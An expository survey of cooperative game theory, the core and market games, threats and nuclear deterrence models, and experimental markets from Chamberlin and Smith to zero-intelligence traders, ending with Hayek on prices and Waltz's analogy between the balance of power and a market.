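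If Ann offers 13, Ben can offer 14, and both he and the seller will gain. The same happens at any price below 15. At 15 or above, Ben can't outbid Ann without losing, and Ann is willing to pay up to 20. The core therefore consists of every price from 15 to 20, with Ann getting the lamp. Ben gets nothing, although his presence raises the lowest possible price from 10 to 15.

Ben is left out of the deal, like the state left out of an alliance, but he can't break it up as that state can. He won't offer more than 15, because that is all the lamp is worth to him. State C can draw on the whole territory for its offer, including the share of the ally its new partner would abandon. If Ben and the seller break away, they can secure only 5 and Ann nothing, so half of the available gain is lost, whereas the total is still 100 when two states break away from the third.

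If another seller appears with an identical lamp and the same minimum of 10, both buyers get a lamp. In the core, both lamps sell at the same price, which can be anywhere from 10 to 15. With a third such seller the price is exactly 10, because a seller without a customer will undercut anything higher. A stable outcome can be very unequal. *Market games and clubs* (Wooders, 2008) describes a market in which each person owns one glove and a matching pair is worth $1. With 100 left gloves and 101 right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets the whole dollar from each pair in the core.

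### From the core to market prices

Shubik's "Edgeworth Market Games" (1959) showed that, if everyone values money at the same constant rate, the core shrinks toward the competitive price as the number of traders grows. Shubik suspected that the result was much more general but could not prove it. He later admitted that the paper contained several false theorems.

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices, together with an allocation of goods, at which everyone buys the best bundle they can afford and supply equals demand. In 1963, the economists Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved that every competitive allocation is in the core, and that if an allocation is not competitive, some coalition can improve on it once there are enough copies of every trader. Their result holds for any number of goods and types of trader, and does not assume that payoffs can be transferred in money. This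 statement of the theorem follows Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*.

*Cooperative Games* (Manea, 2017) gives a short proof of the first part. Suppose a coalition could leave the market, redistribute its own goods and make every member better off. At market prices, each member's new bundle must cost more than the goods that member started with, since otherwise the member would have bought it already. The new bundles together must then cost more than the coalition's original goods, which is impossible because they are the same goods.

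The second part extends Edgeworth's argument about the cloth trader who abandons a partner to deal with two wine traders. With more traders, the two sides of such a coalition can be as close to equal in number as necessary to take advantage of even a slightly unfavourable rate of exchange, for example 100 wine traders with 99 cloth traders. In 1964 the mathematician Robert Aumann described a market with a continuum of traders, each too small to matter, and proved that its core is identical to its set of competitive allocations.

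Shapley and Shubik thought it remarkable that two such different models gave the same answer. In the usual model of competition, people take prices as given and never deal with each other directly, whereas in the core they can talk, collude and trade in any way they like. Serrano adds that the usual model does not explain where prices come from, while the core gives the same allocations without using prices.

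Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubted that a large number of participants would be enough to produce free competition, because people might combine into a few large blocs. In Edgeworth's theory, trade unions had the same effect. But his result for blocs requires members to stay in them, whereas in the core any group of members may leave to make its own deal. Wooders argues that large groups gain no market power from their size when small groups can realise almost all the gains from cooperation.

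A comparison shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose any two people can earn 100 by working as a pair. Three people then have the same problem as the three states, because the one left out can always tempt one of the others away. A stable division would require another 50. With 101 people, 50 pairs earn 5,000 and one person is still left out. Another 50 would again be enough, but that is now less than 0.50 per person, so a small cost of changing partners would keep the pairs together. Now suppose 101 states are dividing a territory worth 100, and any 51 of them can take it all. A division that no 51 states would want to overturn requires a total of at least 198, so the shortfall is 98, compared with 50 for three states.

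### Balanced games

In *On Market Games* (1968, published in a journal in 1969), Shapley and Shubik used the concept of a balanced game to determine exactly which characteristic functions can come from a market.

Suppose each player has one day to divide among coalitions. A coalition earns in proportion to the time all its members spend in it, so half a day earns half of what it could secure in a full day. A game is balanced if no such schedule earns more than all the players would earn by working together for the whole day. The three states' game is not balanced. If each state spends half a day in each of its two possible alliances, the three alliances earn 50 each, or 150 in total, but the states have only 100 together. The sale of the lamp is balanced. For example, if the seller spends half a day with Ann and half with Ben, they earn 5 and 2.5, for a total of 7.5, which is less than the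 10 from a full day with Ann.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley in 1967 proved that a game with transferable payoffs has a core exactly when it is balanced. It is easy to see that a game with a core must be balanced. A core division pays the members of every coalition at least what that coalition could earn. So however the players schedule their day among coalitions, they earn at most what the core division pays them for the day, which is the total they can earn together. Manea derives the other direction from the duality theorem of linear programming.

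A game is totally balanced if it is balanced and remains so when any group of players is considered on its own. Shapley and Shubik give an example of a game that is balanced but not totally balanced. If its payoffs are scaled up, any two of A, B and C can secure 100, a pair that includes D can secure nothing, any three players can secure 100, and all four can secure 200. Giving each player 50 is stable. Without D, the other three have only 100 to divide and any two of them can secure all of it, so the core is empty.

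Shapley and Shubik's main theorem is that market games are exactly the totally balanced games. Every market is balanced because the whole market can do at least as well as any schedule of part-time coalitions. It can give each trader the average of the bundles they would hold in their coalitions, weighted by the time they spend in each. These averages use up exactly the goods that the whole market has, and Shapley and Shubik assume that a trader's payoff from the average of two bundles is at least the average of the payoffs from the two. Any smaller group of the traders is also a market, so the same argument applies to it, and the game is totally balanced.

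To prove the converse, Shapley and Shubik turn any game into a market in which the goods are the players' own time. Each player starts with one unit of their own time, and the value of a bundle of time is the most that players could earn by dividing it among coalitions. If the original game is totally balanced, every coalition can earn exactly as much in this market as in the game. So an alliance or a research team can have the structure of a market even if nobody buys or sells anything, but no market of this kind can reproduce the contest among the three states.

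Shapley and Shubik asked whether some recently discovered games with strange properties could arise in economics, and found that they could. One of their examples, based on a game found by the mathematician William Lucas, is a market with ten traders and ten goods. It has a core but no solution in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, while the reverse is true of the three states.

### What a market takes for granted

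Shapley and Shubik's theorem requires money that everyone can transfer without cost, goods that people can divide as finely as they like, and traders who care only about what they themselves end up with. The last condition rules out a state that buys grain from its neighbour but worries that the neighbour will spend the money on cannon.

All these results also assume binding agreements, as cooperative models do, so they don't cover allies who can break a treaty at will. Manea describes a model of negotiation by Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1994) that makes this assumption explicit. Any player may propose a coalition and a division at any time. The proposal becomes binding once every member of the coalition has accepted it, and then only a new agreement that includes all of them can replace it. When the players' strategies depend only on the current state of the negotiations, every equilibrium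 gives a division in the core, and an equilibrium exists only if the game is totally balanced.

Finally, as Serrano points out, the characteristic function assumes that a coalition can secure its payoff whatever outsiders do. Traders usually can, because they own goods and have a legal right to exchange them, so Ann can outbid Ben but can't stop him from dealing with the seller. In a constant-sum game, outsiders can badly harm a coalition, but the characteristic function already accounts for that harm. Outsiders gain whatever the coalition loses, so the coalition should expect them to do their worst, and the minimax theorem gives the amount it can still secure. Neither argument works when outsiders can harm the coalition only by harming themselves.

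## Why threats and deterrence do not fit the coalition model, 1950 to 1990

Game theorists often value a coalition by assuming that everyone outside it will combine to minimize its payoff. In an encyclopedia entry on cooperative games, written some forty years after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, Shubik called this a "highly pessimistic view" and warned that it can overlook how much the outsiders would lose by doing so. Lloyd Shapley had admitted the problem in 1953. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) report in *Cooperative strategic games* that he wrote that the characteristic function does not distinguish between threats that damage only the threatened party and threats that damage both. Carrying out most threats of violence would damage both sides.

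### One threat, valued three ways

Suppose A and B each hold 10. A can destroy B's 10, at some cost to A, and B cannot harm A. They have 20 between them if A does not attack, and B can pay A not to attack. How much should B pay?

On the worst-case view, A can guarantee itself 10 by keeping the peace, and B can guarantee itself nothing. Together they can secure 20, a surplus of 10. If they split the surplus equally, A gets 15 and B gets 5. A's losses from an attack don't affect this result, because the modeller assumes that A keeps the peace when working out what A can secure, and that A attacks when working out what B can secure. B therefore gives up 5 to A even if the attack would ruin A. The core doesn't depend on those losses either, and contains every division that gives A between 10 and 20.

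The mathematician John Nash dealt with this problem in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his theory, each player declares a single threat, to carry out if the negotiations fail. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total and split equally whatever they gain over carrying out the threats. If the threats would leave A with *a* and B with *b*, and the largest total is *s*, then

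A receives *s*/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2, and B receives *s*/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2.

Only the difference *a* − *b* matters, so A chooses a threat to make it large and B chooses one to make it small. The choice of threats is therefore a zero-sum game, which the minimax theorem solves. (Kalai and Kalai later found the same formula independently. It is the rule that divided the hot-dog vendors' earnings.)

In this example, A and B have 10 each if they keep the peace. If an attack would cost A 100, it would leave A with −90 and B with 0. Threatening it would only weaken A's position, so each keeps 10. If an attack would cost A 2, it would leave A with 8 and B with 0. A would be 8 ahead, so they divide the total of 20 with the same gap, and A receives 14 and B receives 6. The threat is worth making only if the attack would cost A less than it would cost B. If it would cost A nothing, A would receive 15 and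 B would receive 5, the same as on the worst-case view.

Both calculations assume that A would attack if B refused to pay. If A cannot bind itself to do so, it will leave B alone after a refusal, because it has 10 and would have less after an attack. B can foresee this, so it pays nothing.

| Method | Attack costs A 100 | Attack costs A 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Worst-case values, equal split of the surplus** | 15, 5 | 15, 5 |
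| **Nash's theory, with binding threats** | 10, 10 | 14, 6 |
| **No binding threats** | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

### Who would enforce a threat

In a 1950 version of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, Nash derived his solution in two ways. He deduced it from general properties that a solution should have, and he modelled the negotiation as a noncooperative game. Even this kind of model works only if players cannot take back a threat once they have declared it.

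Chan (2024) notes in *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* that the state's contract law can enforce agreements, but it is hard to see how a court could also enforce threats. A buyer who has paid for a bicycle and not received it wants the court to enforce the sale. But if A threatens to attack B unless B pays, and then doesn't attack when B refuses, B is relieved and A avoids the losses an attack would bring, so neither has any reason to complain. Even a world government that enforced every treaty would not make A's threat binding.

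Repeated dealings might give a player a reason to carry out a threat that also harms the player, since the next opponent may then be more compliant. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original setting. However, in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (1990), the political scientist Barry O'Neill doubted that models of reputation fit international crises, because the issues differ from one crisis to the next and officials come and go. All-out nuclear war also could not be repeated often enough to build a reputation.

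Harsanyi extended Nash's theory to more than two players in 1963, as did the economist Roger Myerson in *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* (1978). Kohlberg and Neyman give a simpler formula. For each coalition, they calculate the largest lead in total payoff that its members can guarantee over the outsiders. A player's value is an average of these leads over the coalitions that include the player. In one of their applications, a corrupt official can charge for a building permit by threatening to withhold it. The official may lose almost nothing by withholding a permit, which makes this threat much easier to believe than a threat of war.

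### The garbage game

Harm to outsiders can also prevent any stable agreement. Shapley and Shubik (1969) showed this in *On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* with the garbage game, which Abe (2020) describes in *Buck-passing Dumping in a Pure Exchange Game of Bads*. Each player has a bag of garbage and can dump it in anyone's yard. If some players form a coalition, they dump their bags on the outsiders, and the outsiders dump theirs on the coalition.

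Suppose each of three players has a bag of garbage to dump on someone else, and each bag lowers the payoff of whoever ends up with it by 1. A player acting alone receives two bags, two players acting together receive one, and all three acting together have nobody else to dump on.

| Coalition | What it can secure |
|---|---|
| One player | −2 |
| Two players | −1 |
| All three players | −3 |

The core is empty for the same reason as in the contest among the three states. Each pair can secure −1, so the three players would need a total of at least −1.5 to satisfy every pair, but their total is −3. If each agrees to keep their own bag, for example, any two can do better by dumping on the third. The core is also empty for any larger number of players, because all but one can dump their bags on the one left out. With two players, neither has anyone to ally with against the other, and keeping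 one bag each is stable.

The number of bags stays the same however the players dump them, so this game is constant-sum too. But dumping usually does extra damage. Suppose a bag does 1 unit of harm if its owner keeps it and *h* units if someone else dumps it. If two players betray the third, together they lose *h* from the bag that comes back, compared with 2 if they keep their own bags. If *h* is at least 2, they have no reason to betray the third, so fear of retaliation makes the agreement stable. With ten players, *h* would have to be at least 9, since nine players could get rid of nine bags and receive only one in return. Each additional neighbour therefore makes it more tempting to gang up on one, unlike in a market, where any instability matters less as traders are added.

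An agreement that rests on fear of retaliation need not be fair. Abe studies a version without side payments, in which a group breaks away only if all its members would gain whatever the outsiders did. It is always stable for everyone else to dump on the player with the least garbage, who has the least to throw back, an arrangement Abe calls bullying. If three players start with 3, 12 and 15 units, the first can end up with 27, the second with the first player's 3 and the third with none. The second player could side with the first, but would then risk receiving the third player's 15.

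### Worth that depends on the outsiders

In 1963, the mathematicians Robert Thrall and William Lucas introduced the partition function, which describes such games without assuming that outsiders will do a coalition as much harm as they can. It gives a coalition a separate worth for each way the other players might be grouped.

Suppose three allies face a common enemy. Each can raise one army corps at a cost of 4, and every corps is worth 3 to each ally, whoever pays for it. An ally acting alone does not raise a corps, because it would spend 4 to gain 3. Two allies acting together gain 6 from each corps, so they raise two, and the third benefits without paying.

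| Grouping | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Everyone separate | 0 each |
| A and B together, C separate | 4 for A and B together, 6 for C |
| All three together | 15 in total |

A characteristic function assigns only one number to C acting alone, but C gets 6 if A and B stay together and 0 if they separate. Suppose the three share the 15 equally. C will leave if it expects A and B to stay together, because 6 is more than 5, but will stay if it expects them to separate. Whether the core is empty depends on the same expectations. If any ally who leaves can expect 6, the three would need 18 to stay together and have only 15, so the core is empty. If the others always separate when someone leaves, one ally alone can secure 0 and a pair can secure 4, so the equal division is in the core.

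A modeller who uses a partition function to find a stable agreement therefore has to decide what people expect to happen if members break away. Chander and Tulkens (1997), according to Chan, assumed that everyone outside a coalition would act separately. *On the effects of a common-pool resource on cooperation among firms* (2016) points out that changing the rule for when one outcome displaces another gives a different core. Expectations can also be uncertain, as in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026). In this example, C should leave if it thinks there is more than a five in six chance that A and B will stay together.

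Partition functions also require much more information. With ten players, a characteristic function lists 1,023 numbers and a partition function lists 562,595. To derive a partition function from the actions open to the players, Chan has to assume that the game between the groups has only one solution for each grouping, or that all its solutions give the same payoffs. He considers worst-case values too pessimistic outside zero-sum games, but a worst case always gives a definite number.

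Some recent theorists have kept a single value for each coalition but dropped the assumption that outsiders try to hurt it. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and Pessimistic Approaches for Cooperative Games*, assume that outsiders maximise their own joint benefit. They prove that the core is never empty when people affect others only by narrowing their choices, as when someone takes a place in a queue. This does not make the garbage game stable, because a bag dumped in someone's yard harms them directly, and the model leaves out direct harm. Ray and Vohra (2024) treat what a coalition could get by itself as a minimum that any bargain must respect, whereas in Nash's theory a threat changes the point from which the players divide their gains.

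### Chicken and credible threats

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, writes that none of the examples in Thomas Schelling's 1960 book used coalition models, although these were the main subject of game theory in the 1950s. He argues that this was because these models left out too much of the strategic structure. The characteristic function in a coalition model is a list of capabilities. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that military planners traditionally attended to an enemy's capabilities, "but deterrence is about intentions", and that the hardest part was communicating one's own intentions.

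Many writers on deterrence have used the game of Chicken, named after a dare in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. In Zagare and Slantchev's version, each state ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Both states want to avoid conflict, the outcome in which both defect, but each wants the other to give way. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state does better by giving way if the other defects. There are two equilibria in which neither state randomizes, and in each, one state defects and the other gives way. A state's payoff differs between these equilibria, so Chan's condition fails and there is no single number for what a state can expect to get on its own.

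In a game of Chicken, compromise is not an equilibrium, because either state would do better by defecting while the other cooperated. If the Cold War was such a game, as many theorists assumed, it was hard to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union left each other alone for so long.

If a state in a crisis convinces its opponent that it can't give way, the opponent must choose between backing down and disaster. Schelling and others therefore discussed tactics such as moving first, pretending to be irrational and giving up control. Zagare and Slantchev point out that the same people developed both this advice, which assumed that a state could use the threat of nuclear war for political advantage, and deterrence theory, which began from the absurdity of such a war. The evidence for the tactics is not strong. O'Neill found that few scholars had examined how opponents interpreted displays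 of resolve, and that the findings of those who had, such as Wallace Thies on American signals during the Vietnam War, did not support the elaborate schemes governments had used.

A threat is credible if its maker would want to carry it out after someone defied it. A Nash equilibrium can include threats that are not credible. Suppose A and B each have 10. B first decides whether to pay A 4, and A then decides whether to attack, which would make B lose everything and A lose 2. In one equilibrium, A plans to attack if B refuses, so B pays. B prefers keeping 6 to losing everything, and A loses nothing by planning an attack it never has to carry out. But if B did refuse, A would have 10 if it did not attack and 8 if it did, so it would not want to carry out the threat.

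The economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria in 1975. His refinement, subgame perfect equilibrium, requires each player's plan to be the best available at every point where that player might have to act, including points the players never reach. In the example, the only equilibrium left is the one in which B refuses to pay and A leaves B alone. A deterrent threat works the same way, except that B avoids the attack by not taking some action, rather than by paying.

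In the simplest models, a threat either deters completely or does nothing, depending on whether its maker would gain by carrying it out. O'Neill notes that many nuclear threats fail this test, such as NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. Hundreds of articles on deterrence have tried to work out why an enemy might still take such a threat seriously.

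### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling gives one answer in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. A state that would never choose to start a nuclear war might still do something that raised the risk of one.

Suppose B seizes a territory from A. The territory is worth 30 to A and 10 to B, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Nobody would believe a threat of certain war from A, because A would be giving up 1,000 to recover 30. But A could mobilise its forces in a way that created a 2% chance of war through accident or loss of control. The expected loss to each side is 20, which is less than the territory is worth to A but more than it is worth to B, so B withdraws. A would accept a risk of up to 3%, and B only about 1%.

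If both knew these limits, B would not have seized the territory. When neither is sure of the other's limit, they may take turns raising the risk until one gives in or war begins. The political scientist Robert Powell modelled this kind of contest, known as brinkmanship, in the late 1980s. In his models, a state's resolve may be high or low, and the longer it stays in the crisis, the higher the other state estimates its resolve to be. O'Neill writes that scholars had used "resolve" vaguely, and that Powell's work justified defining it as a ratio of gains and losses because this ratio helps determine who prevails. The highest risks that A and B would accept in the example are ratios of this kind.

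Powell also found conditions under which neither side would challenge the other. Zagare and Slantchev write that for many people this resolved the paradox of mutual deterrence, but Powell was more cautious. In his models, neither player ever chooses all-out war. It starts through a random event, which game theorists call a move by Nature. Powell agreed that using chance to impose a punishment that no rational player would choose "does not really solve the credibility problem". He thought this weakness was already present in Schelling's idea and that the model only made it visible.

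How serious the weakness is depends on how wars start. If a radar operator's mistake or a frightened submarine captain could start a nuclear war, governments in a crisis face a risk they haven't chosen. But if their leaders keep control to the end, somebody has to decide to fire, and the original problem returns. O'Neill doubted that governments could carry out either this scheme or Schelling's other answer, a series of small escalations that increase the pain on both sides.

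Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour objected to the payoffs in models that treat deterrence as a game of Chicken. If conflict is always the worst outcome for both sides, retaliation is irrational, and the modeller has to rely on chance to carry out the threat. In their perfect deterrence theory (2000), only the players can carry out threats. A state may or may not prefer retaliating to giving in, and its opponent is unsure which it prefers. Zagare and Kilgour show that mutual deterrence can be rational even if neither side's threat is fully credible.

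Zagare and Slantchev's survey is favourable to this theory, which Zagare helped to create. The theory is plausible for conventional war, where a state may well prefer fighting to losing a province. It is harder to apply to a nuclear exchange that would destroy both countries, because the modeller has to assume that a government might prefer destruction to retreat.

### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

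O'Neill calls it a myth that American nuclear strategists derived their ideas from game theory, though both critics and admirers have often written that they did. The historian Lawrence Freedman had written that every serious strategist used game matrices until the mid-1960s, and gave the Chicken matrix as an example. In 1957 the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare called Chicken, and strategists soon took up the comparison. But the earliest Chicken matrix O'Neill could find was from 1965, and it was the work of Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician and peace activist.

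O'Neill found almost no game models of nuclear strategy from the years when strategists were forming its main ideas. Roy Licklider surveyed 177 nuclear strategists outside government and found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a leading centre for such work, estimated in 1965 that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelving, and that the pages discussing concepts from game theory "could be counted on one hand". RAND's researchers used game theory mostly for tactical problems, such as when an interceptor should open fire on a bomber.

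Some well-known models of threats and deterrence looked like game theory but used older mathematics. O'Neill says that Daniel Ellsberg, Glenn Snyder and Schelling calculated the best choice against assumed probabilities of what the enemy would do, whereas game theorists derive the enemy's choices from the enemy's own incentives. The Nobel committee's paper on Schelling's 2005 prize makes his work sound more formal, describing his task as working out the equilibria of interesting games. O'Neill accepts that this description fits a few of the models in Schelling's book, including one of two sides that each fear a surprise attack, but he considers them elementary and says that other authors did not build on them for years.

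O'Neill's evidence is strong against the claim that strategists calculated their policies from matrices, but weaker against the claim that game theory influenced them more loosely, because he counts something as a game model only if it states its assumptions precisely and derives the players' best strategies. He acknowledges Rapoport's subtler criticism that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect to solve nuclear dilemmas by abstract reasoning.

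The theory fit some tactical decisions better, where the two sides' interests were nearly opposed. During the insurgency in Malaya, insurgents could storm a British road convoy or snipe at it, and the British could choose between defensive formations. Each day the officer in charge hid a piece of grass in one hand and let a comrade's choice of hand decide the formation, which was in effect a mixed strategy. Haywood's account of Avranches has held up less well. General Bradley seemed to have shown remarkable foresight until documents released later revealed that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's order to attack.

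### Cooperative models of alliances and arms

Zagare and Slantchev judge that cooperative bargaining models have been important in research on conflict between states but, at least until recently, "much less influential" than noncooperative ones. Quite a few cooperative models still existed by 1990. In 1967 Herbert Scarf, who had helped to prove the theorem about the core of a large market, modelled governments that each assign some of their weapons for use against each of the others. He found conditions under which an allocation of military threats is in the core. Threats therefore don't always make agreement unstable, although Scarf's result still requires that governments can commit themselves as a coalition.

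Other theorists altered the bargaining models to make threats expensive. In 1977 Shapley and Aumann revised the standard theory so that a player who makes a threat bears a cost it cannot recover, such as money spent on arms. This accounts for the expense of preparing a threat but not of carrying it out. In the same year, Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator modeled countries that buy weapons to increase their share of a prize, which they then divide according to a version of Nash's bargaining theory. In their model, the weapons also increase the risk of war.

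The same two economists proposed a coalitional game in which the United States and the Soviet Union each consist of three players: a government, an electorate and a military-industrial complex. The two military-industrial complexes cannot collude directly, but each benefits when the other expands, and they know how to coordinate. Models of conflict usually treat each state as one player, so they leave out these shared interests.

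Alliances are the most natural subject for coalition theory, and O'Neill lists many authors who used it to study whether small states join a powerful country or combine against it. Other applications are rarer. He found only one paper, by Shlomo Weber and Hans Wiesmeth (1989), that used the game theory of public goods to study how allies share the burden of defence, although the problem of the three allies and their army corps is of this type. Research on arms control mostly used noncooperative game theory. In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid several leading theorists to study negotiations, and their reports founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information. But the reports were too technical to influence political scientists at the time. No one had applied the newer theories of coalition formation to the countries that signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty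 or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even allies with a common enemy cannot be sure that they will keep their promises to each other. In one of O'Neill's models, allies buy weapons that have no military use to show each other that they would help in a crisis. They would not need to spend this money if their treaty were binding.

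## Unplanned order in markets and in the balance of power, 1945 to 2007

Unlike coalition theory, which starts from agreements, emergence-based explanations such as Adam Smith's account of Amsterdam start from separate choices. In the twentieth century, the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how a market could use knowledge that no single person has, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used the market as a model for relations between states. Both explanations concern self-interested actors whom no one directs. Economists have since reproduced the market result in thousands of classrooms, while scholars of international relations still disagree about whether balances of power tend to form.

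### Hayek on prices

In the 1930s and 1940s, economists debated whether a government could run an economy as well as markets could. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that every economy involves planning and that the dispute was over who should do it, one central authority or many separate people. He argued that the answer depended on which arrangement made fuller use of what people know.

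Nobody knows every resource, technique and preference in an economy. If one mind did, finding the best use of them would be a problem of pure logic, which economists had already solved. Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a manager's knowledge that a machine is idle, or a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are leaving half empty. Statistics cannot convey this to a planner, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. The knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change.

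Leaving decisions to people on the spot solves only half the problem, because they must also adjust their plans to events elsewhere. Hayek's example was a shortage of tin. Suppose four firms each want one ton, which is worth $100 to a solder maker, $80 to a cannery, $60 to a toymaker and $40 to a roofer. If three tons are for sale, the price settles between $40 and $60 and the roofer buys none. If a mine closes and leaves only two tons, the price rises to between $60 and $80 and the toymaker buys none either. The tin goes to the firms that value it most, although none of them knows what it is worth to the others. They also do not need to know that the mine closed. If it had stayed open and a new user had offered $90 for a ton, the toymaker would have faced the same price range and made the same decision.

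The effects spread to substitutes for tin, to substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made of tin. Hayek compared producers to an engineer who watches a few dials. No one in the market sees all of it, but each person knows a little about the neighbouring parts, and their limited views overlap enough for them to pass the relevant information along.

Hayek was impressed that tens of thousands of people would use less tin without anybody ordering them to, though he did not expect the adjustment to be perfect and thought it worked less well when prices were rigid. The price also gives people a reason to use less. The toymaker stops buying because tin now costs more than it is worth to the business, and need not care whether the cannery gets any.

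### Traders in a classroom

Hayek's essay contains no test of how close a real market comes to the best result. The economist Edward Chamberlin had begun running small markets with his Harvard students and described them in *An Experimental Imperfect Market* (1948). Each student received a card with a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept, and walked around the room to find someone to bargain with. In 42 of 46 sessions, the students made more trades than supply and demand predicted. Some of the extra trades involved buyers with low limits or sellers with high ones, whom a single market price would have excluded.

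Vernon Smith, who had taken part as a student, changed two things in the ten experiments he reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). Traders called out bids and offers for everyone to hear, and they repeated the session several times with the same cards. In the first experiment, 11 buyers had limits from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and 11 sellers had costs covering the same range. Each could trade one unit per session. Supply and demand met at a price of $2.00 and six trades, though the sixth would add nothing to the total gain because the buyer's limit equaled the seller's cost.

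| Session | Trades | Average price | Typical deviation from $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| **2** | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| **3** | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| **4** | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| **5** | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

None of the traders knew the others' limits, so none could have calculated the $2.00 price. Smith concluded that even a few traders would tend toward the competitive price if bids were public and they could not collude.

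Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how clever traders have to be by replacing people with computer programs that made random bids and offers. One kind of program could bid any amount from 1 to 200. The other could not buy for more than its limit or sell for less than its cost. Gode and Sunder ran five markets with each kind of program and with human traders, and measured what share of the greatest possible total gain the traders achieved.

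| Traders | Average share of the possible gain | Lowest share in any of the five markets |
|---|---|---|
| **Random, with losses allowed** | 78.3% | 48.8% |
| **Random, with losses forbidden** | 98.7% | 97.1% |
| **People** | 97.6% | 90.2% |

A market with four traders shows why the ban on losses matters. Two buyers value a good at 100 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 80. The greatest total gain is 60, from a single trade between the first buyer and the first seller. If losses are allowed, all four eventually trade, and the total gain is 40 whoever trades with whom. If losses are forbidden, the wrong pairs may still form and produce 40. But the first buyer bids higher on average and the first seller offers lower, so they are the most likely to trade with each other. After they do, the other two cannot trade without a loss, so the total gain stays at 60.

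The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' average price comes close to the competitive price only when the supply and demand schedules have roughly symmetrical slopes. Human traders do better because they learn from earlier prices. Gode and Sunder's experiment therefore shows that traders can achieve a large total gain without much intelligence, but it doesn't show that any collection of traders will find the competitive price.

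Classroom experiments in many countries have reproduced Vernon Smith's result. Lin, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2020) analyzed records of these experiments in *Evidence of General Economic Principles of Bargaining and Trade from 2,000 Classroom Experiments*. Some were auctions like Smith's, in which prices and quantities were consistently close to the theory's predictions. Traders with the most to gain also tended to trade earlier, as they do in the four-trader example. In the rest, one student proposed how to divide a sum of money with another, and both got nothing if the other refused. If people cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, but these students accepted equal splits more often than slightly unequal ones. The theory therefore predicted behavior in markets much better than behavior between two people dividing a sum.

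### Many markets at once

In Smith's experiments, a higher price always meant that fewer people wanted to buy and more wanted to sell. In an economy with many goods this need not be true, because a change in one price alters people's incomes and their demand for everything else. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that, under standard assumptions, some set of prices makes supply equal demand in every market at once. They did not prove that only one such set exists, or that trading leads to it.

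Between 1972 and 1974, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed why no general proof was available. Even if every consumer is rational, total demand has to satisfy only a few weak conditions, one of which is that doubling all prices and incomes leaves it unchanged. Within those conditions, and setting aside prices near zero, total demand can respond to prices in almost any way. An economy of rational people may therefore have several equilibria, or one that prices never approach.

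Herbert Scarf had already found an example in 1960. In it, one person owns a unit of bread, another a unit of wine, and a third a unit of cheese. The bread owner wants equal amounts of bread and wine, the wine owner wants equal amounts of wine and cheese, and the cheese owner wants equal amounts of cheese and bread. In the only equilibrium, all three prices are equal and everyone sells half of what they own. Suppose instead that the price of bread starts at 2 and the other prices start at 1.

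| | Price | Amount people want | Amount available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bread** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Wine** | 1 | 7/6 | 1 |
| **Cheese** | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |

In Scarf's model economy, prices can circle around the equilibrium forever. Suppose the price of bread is too high but stays the same because demand equals supply. Wine is scarce, so its price rises, while cheese is in surplus, so its price falls. The price of bread starts to fall only after these changes, and by the time it has come down, wine is the expensive good. The cycle continues if each price keeps rising or falling in proportion to the shortage or surplus. Anderson, Plott and colleagues (2004), in *Global Instability in Experimental General Equilibrium*, recreated this economy with human traders and public bids, and found that average prices moved around the equilibrium in the direction the model predicted.

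These results leave Hayek's account of the tin shortage mostly intact, since he claimed only that people would move in the right direction. But they weaken the belief that free exchange must bring a whole economy into balance. Economists have strong evidence that single markets reach a balance, but no comparable theorem about all markets together.

### Waltz's analogy with the market

Politicians and historians had written about the balance of power for centuries, often as a policy that wise statesmen should follow. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that balances would form even if nobody wanted them. He took the idea from the economic theory of markets. A market arises from people and firms separately pursuing their own aims, and it then constrains all of them, whatever they intended. In Waltz's view, states create an international system in the same way. He assumed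 only that no authority stands above the states and that the states want to survive.

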